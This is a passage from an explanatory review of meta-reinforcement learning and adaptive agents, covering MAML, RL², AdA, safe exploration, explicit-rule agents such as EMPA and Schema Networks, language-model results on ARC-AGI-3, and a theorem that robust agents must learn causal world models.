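For example, suppose a policy has a single weight *w*, and its error is *w*² on task A and 3(*w* − 4)² on task B. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at *w* = 3, where the combined error is lowest. But with a step size of 0.1, one gradient step moves the weight 20 per cent of the way to A's best weight or 60 per cent of the way to B's. MAML therefore starts closer to A's best weight, at about 1.7. After one step from there on each task separately, the combined error is 4.4, compared with 6.2 from the ordinary starting point.

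MAML needs experience of the new task to compute its updates, and a poor starting policy may not find any reward. It also prepares only the starting weights, so an agent that has adapted to one task may no longer adapt as well to the next. The agent could return to the starting weights, but it would first have to detect an unannounced change.

### Copying a learning algorithm

RL² agents discover their own way of learning, which can take a great deal of practice. Algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a network to copy an existing learning algorithm. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. Researchers run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and record every episode, from the first clumsy attempts to the final skilled ones. They then train a transformer,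 a network that can look back at any part of a long sequence, to predict each recorded action from the history before it:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \text{history})$$

The recorded agent gets better over time, so the transformer can predict its actions well only by reproducing that improvement. On a new task, the transformer adds its own attempts to the history and keeps improving without any change to its weights. A network trained only on expert episodes would have no examples of how an agent goes from failing to succeeding.

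Training on recordings creates another difficulty, because the agent later has to interpret experience it collected itself. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network may identify the task from the recorded agent's habits. For instance, if every recording with a goal on the left shows an agent walking left, the network may treat walking left as evidence of where the goal is. It may then misjudge a new task when the agent explores to the left. The paper's method, MetaSTAR, discourages this shortcut, which is similar to the one seen in Pong, by training the task description to predict how states and rewards follow from actions.

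### AdA's task space and training

RL² and MAML were usually tested on narrow sets of tasks, such as running at different speeds. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) applied the principle of RL² on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their DeepMind agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), plays in XLand 2.0, a three-dimensional world of coloured blocks, balls and pyramids seen in first person.

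Every XLand task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as it meets that goal. The task may also have production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow ball and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent receives the goal and a description of the rules, but the program can hide an entire rule, one of its objects or its condition, in which case the agent has to experiment.

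Goals and rules alone allow at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. For training, a program generated a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. To make a single-player game, it chose a goal and a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It also added useless objects and dead-end rules that can destroy objects the player needs. An agent that tries everything at random can therefore make the task impossible for the rest of that attempt.

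The agent had one to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset to its starting state after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory. It also received the number of attempts left, so it could learn to use the early ones to explore.

Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. The curriculum therefore selected tasks by regret, as in the maze training described earlier, and kept an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret. Most of the time, the program tested a new random task and added it to the archive if its estimated regret was higher than the lowest there. Otherwise, it trained the agent on a task from the archive. It estimated regret from the size of the value errors in the agent's last attempt, since errors in earlier attempts may reflect useful exploration. As AdA improved, the archive filled with more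 complex tasks. Agents trained on random tasks adapted much less well.

AdA's main version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. Training took about five weeks on 64 specialized chips, including a week to train a smaller agent whose choices AdA copied at first. A plain recurrent network could not adapt well in XLand. Most of AdA's advantage over it came from attention, which lets a transformer look up specific earlier moments.

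### AdA compared with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and extra attempts improved its score on more than 80 per cent of them. They also designed 30 single-player tasks by hand to compare AdA with people. In one, the player must hold a black cube that does not exist at first. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently in later attempts. With eight attempts, its final score was close to that of a version given extra training on the hand-made tasks.

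For the comparison, 100 people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn XLand's controls and rules. Each person then played all 30 test tasks, with one, two, three, five or eight attempts at each. Nobody repeated a task with a different number of attempts, because people, unlike AdA, cannot clear their memory. Technical problems interrupted 3.4 per cent of the games, which left an average of about 19 results for each combination of task and number of attempts.

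Median scores for both AdA and the human players rose with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA improved at least as quickly as the players, especially over the first few attempts. Players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also compared each group's progress with its own best score. These rates of improvement followed very different preparation. AdA had practised for billions of steps in XLand, while the players had 23 practice tasks and a lifetime of other experience.

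People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of them, Spacer Tool, requires using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand's training tasks. AdA could also solve a few tasks that people couldn't, such as Small Workstation, probably because these required precise control.

AdA's training also limited how long it kept learning. When trained with up to six attempts per task, it stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept adapting for more than 30 minutes.

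### Tasks outside the training range

The main objection to meta-RL is that an agent may only be recognizing which training task a new one resembles. Moeini and colleagues say that most meta-RL methods without weight updates work this way. This approach is limited because, under the belief formula, no evidence can raise the probability of a task that starts at zero. An agent trained on the bandit above could not discover a machine that pays only when a player alternates between the arms.

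*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) tested several methods on a navigation task with goals outside the training range and rewards only near the goal. None solved it consistently. The VariBAD agent followed a fixed path to the left and did not explore elsewhere. Adding gradient updates to methods that adapt through memory made them perform better than MAML, so an agent may benefit from further training when memory alone does not let it adapt.

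How far performance falls outside the training range depends on the method. On simulated robots, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports a steady score of about −100 for TrMRL, a transformer agent, and unstable scores between −100 and −300 for VariBAD. VariBAD had nevertheless done better than RL² on the standard tasks. AdA has the same limit on a larger scale, since even 25 billion tasks did not prepare it to use a spacer. In early tests, human demonstrations helped AdA on some tasks but could not make up for what its training had left out.

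### Two opposite failures in ColorGrid

Grigsby and colleagues used ColorGrid, the world of 81 coloured cells described earlier, to study new rewards separately from new environments. A program can give every cell a new reward, and it can also rearrange the cells, which changes where each move leads. The researchers varied the number of layouts and reward functions in training, then gave a version of RL² and behaviour foundation models six episodes on each test task.

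The RL² agent learned the training tasks but did poorly on new ones until training included both many layouts and many reward functions. With only a few reward functions, it learned to look for those rewards and ignored others. The behaviour foundation models, by contrast, failed once training covered several layouts. Both kinds of agent learned from recordings of random play, data that suits behaviour foundation models better than RL².

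MetaBFM, the hybrid method, first deals with unfamiliar layouts. A separate network reads recent steps and summarizes how the current environment works, and the rest of the agent receives this summary with every observation. The network learns by guessing which action the agent took between two moments and by predicting its own features of the next moment. In the humanoid test described earlier, a summary of this kind reduced the motion-copying error from 132.7 to 121.5 in familiar conditions and from 151.6 to 145.9 in unfamiliar ones.

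MetaBFM then trains one policy to serve several purposes. For each action it maximizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{SF}} + \alpha\,Q_R$$

where $Q_{\text{SF}}$ is the value that successor features predict for the inferred reward. $Q_R$ is an ordinary learned value for a mixture of rewards, in which β is the weight on the task's own reward and 1 − β is the weight on a bonus for new experience. Training varies both settings. With α and β at 1, the agent behaves like ordinary meta-RL. With both at 0, it works out the reward during play and selects a suitable behaviour. With α at 1 and β at 0, it explores.

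Grigsby and colleagues trained the agent on 10,000 variations of a simulated body, always with the same reward for walking. Ordinary meta-RL adapted to new bodies but not to new rewards for walking backwards or crouching. MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-RL on walking when both settings were 1. When both were 0, MetaBFM kept improving on the new behaviours for far longer than the two episodes per task it was given in training.

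MetaBFM matched meta-RL on the 45 training tasks in Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a robot arm, but it failed on all five held-out tasks, whether it followed the reward directly or tried to infer it. It did adapt to a simpler new goal, moving the gripper to a hidden position. The designers choose α and β for each test, but after an unannounced change, an agent would have to choose the setting itself.

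### A memory that trains itself

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on new kinds of Meta-World task. A recurrent network has to compress everything it has seen into its hidden state. A standard transformer can look up past steps directly, but its computation grows with the square of the length of its history. METTA uses a small network as its memory and updates that network's weights by gradient descent at every time step. It stores a summary at the end of each episode and retrieves the summaries that seem most relevant in later episodes. It combines memory across episodes, as in RL², with gradient updates during use, as in MAML, but the updates change only the memory.

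METTA succeeded in more than half of its attempts at kinds of Meta-World task held out from training, beating other methods by up to about 40 percentage points. This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to do more than repeat its training tasks. But the held-out tasks used the same robot arm and table, and the agent could see the goal's position, so it had less to discover than in a completely unfamiliar environment.

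METTA relied on its trainable memory mainly when it had to search for information. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, it visited 45 per cent of the maze, compared with 33 per cent for TrMRL, and needed 195 steps on average instead of 373. Switching off the memory's updates greatly reduced the agent's success in the maze. The updates made little difference on a Meta-World test where the agent could see the goal, but when the goal in a pushing task was hidden, an agent without them was still behind one with them after 25 episodes.

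### Exploring within a safety budget

An agent that adapts through trial and error may cause damage before it learns what to avoid. Moeini and colleagues therefore give each action a cost as well as a reward and set a budget δ for the cost of each episode. Their method, SCARED, trains a policy to maximize

$$\sum_k G_k - \lambda \sum_k \max(0,\, C_k - \delta)$$

where $G_k$ is the expected reward in episode *k*, $C_k$ is its expected cost and λ is the size of the penalty. For example, if the budget is 5 and two episodes cost 8 and 2, their average is within the budget. The agent still pays a penalty for the first, because a cheap episode cannot cancel an expensive one. Training raises λ while any episode's expected cost exceeds the budget. The agent also receives its remaining budget as an input, so it can become more cautious as costs accumulate.

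One test used a nine-by-nine grid with 25 hidden obstacles and a hidden goal. The agent could see only its own position, so it had to learn where the obstacles were by stepping on them. In training, most obstacles and goals were near the centre, but in the test they were mostly near the edges. SCARED earned more reward and incurred less cost in successive episodes without changing its weights. The same happened on simulated robots. With a higher cost limit, the agent explored more boldly and earned more reward, and nearly every episode stayed within its limit.

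A safe version of algorithm distillation came close in the grid but did worse on the robots, and it did not adjust reliably to different budgets. MAML with a cost penalty did not adapt well in any environment. SCARED's budget limits expected cost, so it cannot guarantee that a particular attempt will be safe. The obstacles also stayed in place throughout each test. If one moved, the agent might follow a remembered route that had become dangerous.

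### When the task changes during a trial

The rules of an AdA task and the goal in METTA's maze also stay the same until the trial ends. An agent that trains only on such tasks has no reason to learn when to distrust old evidence, and the bandit calculation shows how slowly even an ideal agent would reverse its choice. Run and Ding therefore warn against blaming network size for a failure after a reward change when the agent may never have trained on tasks where old evidence became wrong.

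*VariBAD* reports that RL² sometimes performed worse from one episode to the next in a running task. The paper suggests that the sudden change in the robot's position and speed when it returned to the start may have altered the hidden state, which serves as the agent's memory, so that it no longer described the task properly.

In *DynaMITE-RL*, Liang, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) directly tested changes within an episode. One task resembled the switching bandit. An agent on a five-by-five grid could see two possible goals, but only one gave a reward, and the rewarding goal changed at unannounced times. In an example run, the VariBAD agent reached the first goal and stayed there after the reward had moved.

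VariBAD assumes the task stays the same throughout an episode and trains its current belief to predict the whole episode, including steps after a change. The new method, DynaMITE-RL, also estimates whether the hidden task has just changed. It learns how one task tends to follow another and trains each belief only on the steps between two changes. The table gives the average score per episode for agents that all trained with changing tasks.

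| Task | RL² | VariBAD | DynaMITE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two alternating goals | 33.4 | 31.8 | 42.9 |
| Robot arm following a moving goal | −150.6 | −102.4 | −8.4 |
| Running at a target speed that changes | −513.2 | −363.5 | −146.0 |
| Scratching an itch that moves along a person's arm | 50.4 | 81.8 | 231.2 |

RL² scored low despite being trained on changes, so such experience does not ensure fast reversal. A recurrent network could in principle carry out the bandit calculation, but ordinary training did not produce an equally effective solution in these tasks. DynaMITE-RL benefited most from learning how the hidden task changes. Without that part, it did only slightly better than VariBAD.

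In the running task, VariBAD's score fell sharply as changes became more frequent, while DynaMITE-RL's fell less. When the target changed at every step, the two methods performed about equally.

These experiments did not include agents trained only on fixed tasks, so they do not measure how much worse such agents would do. The changes also followed patterns that the agents had encountered in training. DynaMITE-RL could learn what kind of change to expect, but that would help much less with a change unlike any in its training.

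## Do explicit rules or large pretrained models match human flexibility?

Lake and colleagues argued that people adapt quickly because they bring knowledge of objects, causes and other people's intentions to every new task. Researchers have tried to give agents similar knowledge in two ways. Some build part of it in, so that the agent describes its world as objects that follow rules and can correct one rule at a time. Others train a very large network on a large amount of varied data so that it picks up the knowledge itself. Some rule-based agents learn simple games about as quickly as people do, and since September 2026 the best pretrained models have needed fewer moves than people to solve unfamiliar puzzle games. Researchers have much less evidence about what either kind of agent does when a rule it has already learned stops being true.

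### Planning backwards from a reward

The Breakout agent in *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) learns how the game works and uses that knowledge to plan its moves, instead of learning a policy. A separate vision system turns each image into a list of objects, or parts of objects, with attributes such as type and position. The agent learns schemas, small rules that each predict one attribute or reward at the next moment. One schema might predict a reward when the ball touches a brick.

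A schema makes its prediction only if all its conditions hold. Several schemas can predict the same event, so the agent can store different causes of it separately. The ideal set of schemas would minimize

$$\frac{\text{wrong predictions}}{\text{all predictions}} + C \times \text{number of conditions}$$

where C sets the penalty for complexity. Finding the exact minimum takes too long, so the program adds one schema at a time. Each new schema has to explain events that the earlier ones missed, and it must never predict an event that did not happen. To plan, the agent looks for the soonest reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the schemas to find the actions that lead to it.

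Kansky and colleagues trained this agent for 100,000 frames on a small version of Breakout and then tested it on new layouts without further training. For comparison, they trained A3C, a model-free deep agent, for 200,000 frames on ordinary Breakout. One version of A3C also received information about the objects. The table gives average scores.

| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
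|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on ordinary Breakout, so raising the paddle did not hurt its performance. Kansky and colleagues do not give A3C's score on ordinary Breakout, so it is hard to judge how much the change hurt A3C. A3C was also trained for a thousandth as long as most agents in the HackAtari tests.

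These variations changed the layout but not the rules. The ball still bounced and the bricks still gave points, so the Schema Network had nothing to relearn. A changed rule would be a harder test, because the learning method assumes that the same situation always has the same outcome. Kansky and colleagues removed contradictions from the data before training, but after an unannounced rule change, contradictions between old and new outcomes are the agent's evidence of the change.

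### EMPA and 90 games

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested a similar idea on a much wider range of games. Their agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), describes each game as a short program that lists the kinds of objects, how they move, what happens when two of them touch, and what wins or loses the game.

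Even with only ten kinds of objects, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ such programs are possible. EMPA compares them using Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a program, *s* is the sequence of game states so far and *a* is the sequence of actions. EMPA gives every program the same prior probability p(θ), so it favours the one that best predicts what has happened. If a blue block disappears when the player touches it, EMPA rules out programs in which blue blocks act as walls.

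EMPA also plans its exploration. If it has never seen the player touch a green block, it makes that contact a goal, even if the route is long. The planner runs the most probable program as a simulator and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It adds reward for completing intermediate steps and for moving closer to the next one, because many of the games give no points until the end.

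The tests covered 27 basic games and their variants, 90 in all, with four to six levels each. Twenty people played each game, from a total of 300 participants. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so players could not guess from its picture that something was a key or a monster. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

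For example, a player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps has an efficiency of 1 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps has an efficiency of 0.4 × 2 ÷ 250,000 = 0.0000032, which is about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA was more efficient than people on about two thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people and EMPA needed only a few contacts. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random actions, it failed on many games, so the rules alone do not explain its efficiency.

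EMPA's design also suits the kind of goal that Lake and colleagues proposed for Frostbite, because its planner can search for any outcome that the program describes. Tsividis and colleagues suggest goals such as losing as fast as possible or touching each type of object exactly once, but they did not test them. They also did not measure recovery from a changed rule, because no participant played more than one variant of the same game.

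EMPA would probably need changes to pass such a test. It assumes that contact between two kinds of objects always has the same effect, and it searches for one program that explains all its observations. If a key stopped working halfway through, that program would have to account for the evidence from both before and after the change. EMPA would need a way to set the old evidence aside, like the agents with replay buffers described earlier.

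### A corrected rule and a slow policy

WorldCloner, the agent that Balloch and colleagues built for their novelty tests, did face changed rules. It combines learned rules with an ordinary neural policy trained with PPO. Each learned rule has an action, an effect and a range of situations in which it applies. For example, one rule might be that moving forward shifts the agent by one square anywhere between columns 1 and 5.

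After each step of its initial training, WorldCloner compares the result with its rules. If a rule predicted the right effect, nothing changes. If the effect is familiar but occurred outside the rule's range, WorldCloner widens the range. If a rule applied but predicted the wrong effect, it splits the range to exclude that situation. If no rule fits, it adds a new one.

Once the policy works well, WorldCloner stops learning and only checks for wrong predictions. It resumes learning when the same rule fails repeatedly or the same situation keeps producing a wrong prediction. It then trains the policy on 60 per cent real experience and 40 per cent experience simulated from the corrected rules. When the simulated share was larger, the agent did not fully recover.

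The table gives the number of game steps each agent needed to adapt, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner found the route across the safe lava that DreamerV2 missed, but its rules do not explain the discovery, because they could help only after the agent had stepped on the lava. Plain PPO found the route too, and Balloch and colleagues attribute both discoveries to small random variations in the agents' policies. Both agents took more than 25,000 steps to react.

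WorldCloner needed 138,000 policy updates to adapt to the safe lava, almost the same as PPO's 139,000. The rules barely reduced the training the policy needed, but they allowed 40 per cent of it to take place in simulation. With the changed key, WorldCloner also needed fewer updates, 1.63 million compared with PPO's 2.25 million.

The changed key also shows that an agent can correct a rule long before its policy works again. After a single observation, WorldCloner can replace its rule that the yellow key opens the door, but it still took almost a million steps to recover. The new rule records only that the yellow key fails, so the agent still has to discover that the blue key works, and its neural policy has to unlearn the old route. An agent like EMPA, which plans directly from its rules, would have no old policy to unlearn, and it might discover the working key sooner by deliberately trying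 the other one.

### Rules that a language model edits

A language model can propose rules, so people do not have to write every one by hand. In *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used this approach on three Atari-style games. Their agent stores facts about objects, weighted rules for choosing actions, short routines such as a rescue, and mechanisms that predict each action's effects. Every rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total.

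After each round of play, the program looks for mistakes in the agent's gameplay, its answers to questions about how the game works, and its predictions. To test a prediction, it saves the game, tries a sequence of actions, and compares the result with what the mechanisms predicted. The language model then suggests small edits. By default, the program accepts an edit only if it improves the score, the answers or the predictions without making any of them much worse.

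Shindo and colleagues then sped up one part of each game and let this agent and a PPO agent keep learning for the same amount of new play. The table gives scores as a percentage of each agent's score before the change.

| Change | PPO at first | PPO later | Explicit model at first | Explicit model later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster monkeys in Kangaroo | 54 | 66 | 71 | 94 |
| Oxygen runs out faster in Seaquest | 46 | 60 | 65 | 90 |
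| Faster bombs in King Kong | 38 | 53 | 61 | 86 |

The explicit model lost less at first and recovered more. In Kangaroo it regained about four fifths of its loss, while PPO regained about a quarter. This is the most direct evidence that explicit rules help after a change, because both agents were already trained and had to learn about the change by playing.

However, PPO had not played all the original games well. It scored 524 points in the original Seaquest, compared with 11,716 for the explicit model, so its recovery there is weak evidence of how a skilled deep agent would recover. The language model had probably also learned about these well-known games from its training data. Shindo and colleagues did not test recovery in a simpler symbolic agent that learned from score alone, although that agent had done almost as well in the original Kangaroo. It is therefore unclear how much the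 questions and predictions contributed to recovery.

The explicit model was also far from complete. When the program tried actions that the agent had not taken, the mechanisms correctly predicted 61 per cent of the resulting changes in Kangaroo and 38 per cent in King Kong. A decision tree, the best of the simpler predictors, correctly predicted 21 and 14 per cent.

### Changes that the rules cannot express

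An agent can correct a rule only if it has the terms to state the new one. EMPA's programs allow 14 types of interaction, such as destroying, teleporting or collecting an object, and all of them require contact. If a magnet began to pull the player from a distance, EMPA could not describe it correctly however long it played. Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA the language the games were written in, so the right description was nearly always available. They say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well if the language matched the games less closely. Shindo and colleagues note that their agent's vocabulary limits it in the same way.

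All these agents also receive objects or symbols in some form, while DQN must find objects in the pixels. In the HackAtari tests, a list of objects largely protected agents from changed colours but not from most changes in gameplay. Schema Networks and EMPA add a model of causes and a planner, so their results cannot be credited to object inputs alone.

### Pretrained models and new rules

A large language model starts with a much broader vocabulary. Its training text covers keys, magnets and many games, and it can follow a new rule given as a sentence. In 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested how further training affects this ability. Their card game asked a model to make 24 using arithmetic on the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In another test, the researchers changed the colour of the cards.

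Models trained to copy worked solutions did worse on the changed versions than they had before this training, while models trained by reinforcement learning did better. Broad pretraining therefore does not prevent later training from fitting a model too closely to one set of rules. However, the instructions stated how to count the cards, so the test measured whether models could follow a new rule but not whether they could discover one.

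*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ORBIT, which trains language models to discover what they need to know by playing a task. It applies the principle of RL² and AdA to a model pretrained on a large amount of text. The model plays the same task three times in a row, keeps a record of all its attempts and earns a point for each success. A failed first attempt loses only one point if it reveals how to succeed in the next two.

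For each training task, ORBIT compares four separate runs of three attempts each. If the runs contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successes, the average is 1, so training makes the choices in the last run more likely and those in the first run less likely. The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the models on two games not used in this training, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind.

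ORBIT raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate in the third attempt from 22 to 55 per cent in mazes and from 27 to 59 per cent in Mastermind. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games, with a reward for single attempts, gave 45 per cent in mazes and 21 per cent in Mastermind, the latter slightly worse than before training. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with ORBIT matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When comparing model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported the best version of each model from its first 100 training steps, judged by third-attempt success on the test games, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic.

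ORBIT's task stays the same for all three attempts, and the model's instructions state this. Like other agents trained only on fixed tasks, the model therefore has little incentive to check whether what it learned earlier still holds.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

GPT-5.2 no longer represents the best models. The largest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that appeared in March 2026. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs.

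GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in early July 2026. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2 per cent. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2.

How a model keeps its memory makes a large difference to these scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an early example in which GPT-5.6 used one setting that kept its earlier reasoning and another that condensed long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up.

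ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two set-ups directly. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which uses the developer's own memory features, it also keeps its hidden reasoning. The table gives Astra's percentage scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With the developer's memory features |
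|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for Astra's higher score. But the harness's memory features contain no information about the games. They let the model reuse what it has already worked out, as people do without a harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 also used such features for its perfect score.

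ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. With the memory features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could solve the games. People and Astra prepared very differently, as in the AdA comparison, but slow learning is no longer a general limit of neural networks on unfamiliar games.

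Smaller models have not caught up. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, scored 89 per cent on the original ARC-AGI puzzles but under 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the winning entry in the separate competition for programs that run offline scored 72.6 per cent.

Astra's notes also make the two approaches harder to separate. It kept track of objects, positions and rules in a shorthand that it invented as it played each game, whereas EMPA's designers chose a language for its rules in advance. One note listed the order in which to extend and retract coloured parts of a machine, and another gave the player's position and direction on a certain turn. When ARC Prize let it run code, Astra wrote small programs to model the games and search for solutions. In a maze with guards, one program compared Astra's predictions with what happened.

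An agent also needs a program that checks predictions to notice when a rule has changed, but ARC-AGI-3 does not test this directly. A perfect score shows that a model can learn how an unfamiliar game works, not how quickly it would give up a rule that had worked for the last hour. AutumnBench, the collection of grid worlds described earlier, tests this more directly because one of its three types of task requires the player to notice when the rules have changed. People did better than the three models in its original 2025 study, but the study did not include any of the models that now lead ARC-AGI-3.

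### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent of any design must have learned a causal model of its environment if it does well under a large enough set of changes. Such a model describes which variables affect which others, so it predicts what happens when someone changes one of them.

The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a hidden switch is on and earns 1 point if it is right. Normally the switch is on 70 per cent of the time, so the best guess is "on". Now someone forces the switch off with probability *q* and tells the agent the value of *q*. The chance that the switch is on falls to 0.7 × (1 − q), and the best guess becomes "off" once *q* passes about 0.29. An observer who sees the agent change its guess at this point, *q*\*, can work backwards to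 the switch's normal behaviour:

$$p = \frac{0.5}{1 - q^*} = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.286} \approx 0.7$$

The same method can reveal causes. If a hidden timer affects the switch, fixing the timer at one value should shift the *q* at which the agent changes its guess. If the switch affects the timer instead, fixing the timer should make no difference. By testing many combinations of such interventions, the observer can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the reward.

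An observer can recover only a less exact model from an agent that makes small mistakes. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to 0.05 points on average, it may change its guess a little too early or too late, and the observer's estimate could lie anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.74. Richens and Everitt proved that for small shortfalls, the largest possible error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved the reverse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient to find good choices after such changes.

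The theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that the agent does well after every possible mixture of local changes, which alter a variable's value without regard to the other variables. An agent that does well after only some of these mixtures may have learned only part of the model. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in which a variable influences the outcome without ever affecting the best choice.

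Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows what has changed. Their theorem also applies to unannounced changes, because these are harder, and an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much as one that is told. The theorem does not cover changes of reward. An agent with a full causal model could work out the best choices for a new reward, but only after finding out what that reward was.

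The theorem also excludes most of the games in the earlier sections, because it covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as guessing the state of a switch but not picking up a key. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about agents that can achieve many different goals over several steps.

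The theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will produce a causal model. When two cues nearly always agree, like the positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, an agent needs either experience in which they differ or a prior assumption about how such games work. Schema Networks and EMPA get their assumptions from their designers, while a pretrained model may get them from descriptions of other games.

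The theorem also does not specify what form the causal model takes. In the example, the agent might store the figure of 70 per cent as a written number or spread it across millions of weights, and the observer would recover it from the same choices either way. The result supports Lake and colleagues' view that flexible behaviour depends on causal knowledge, but it does not settle whether designers have to build that knowledge in or whether an agent has to write it out as rules.
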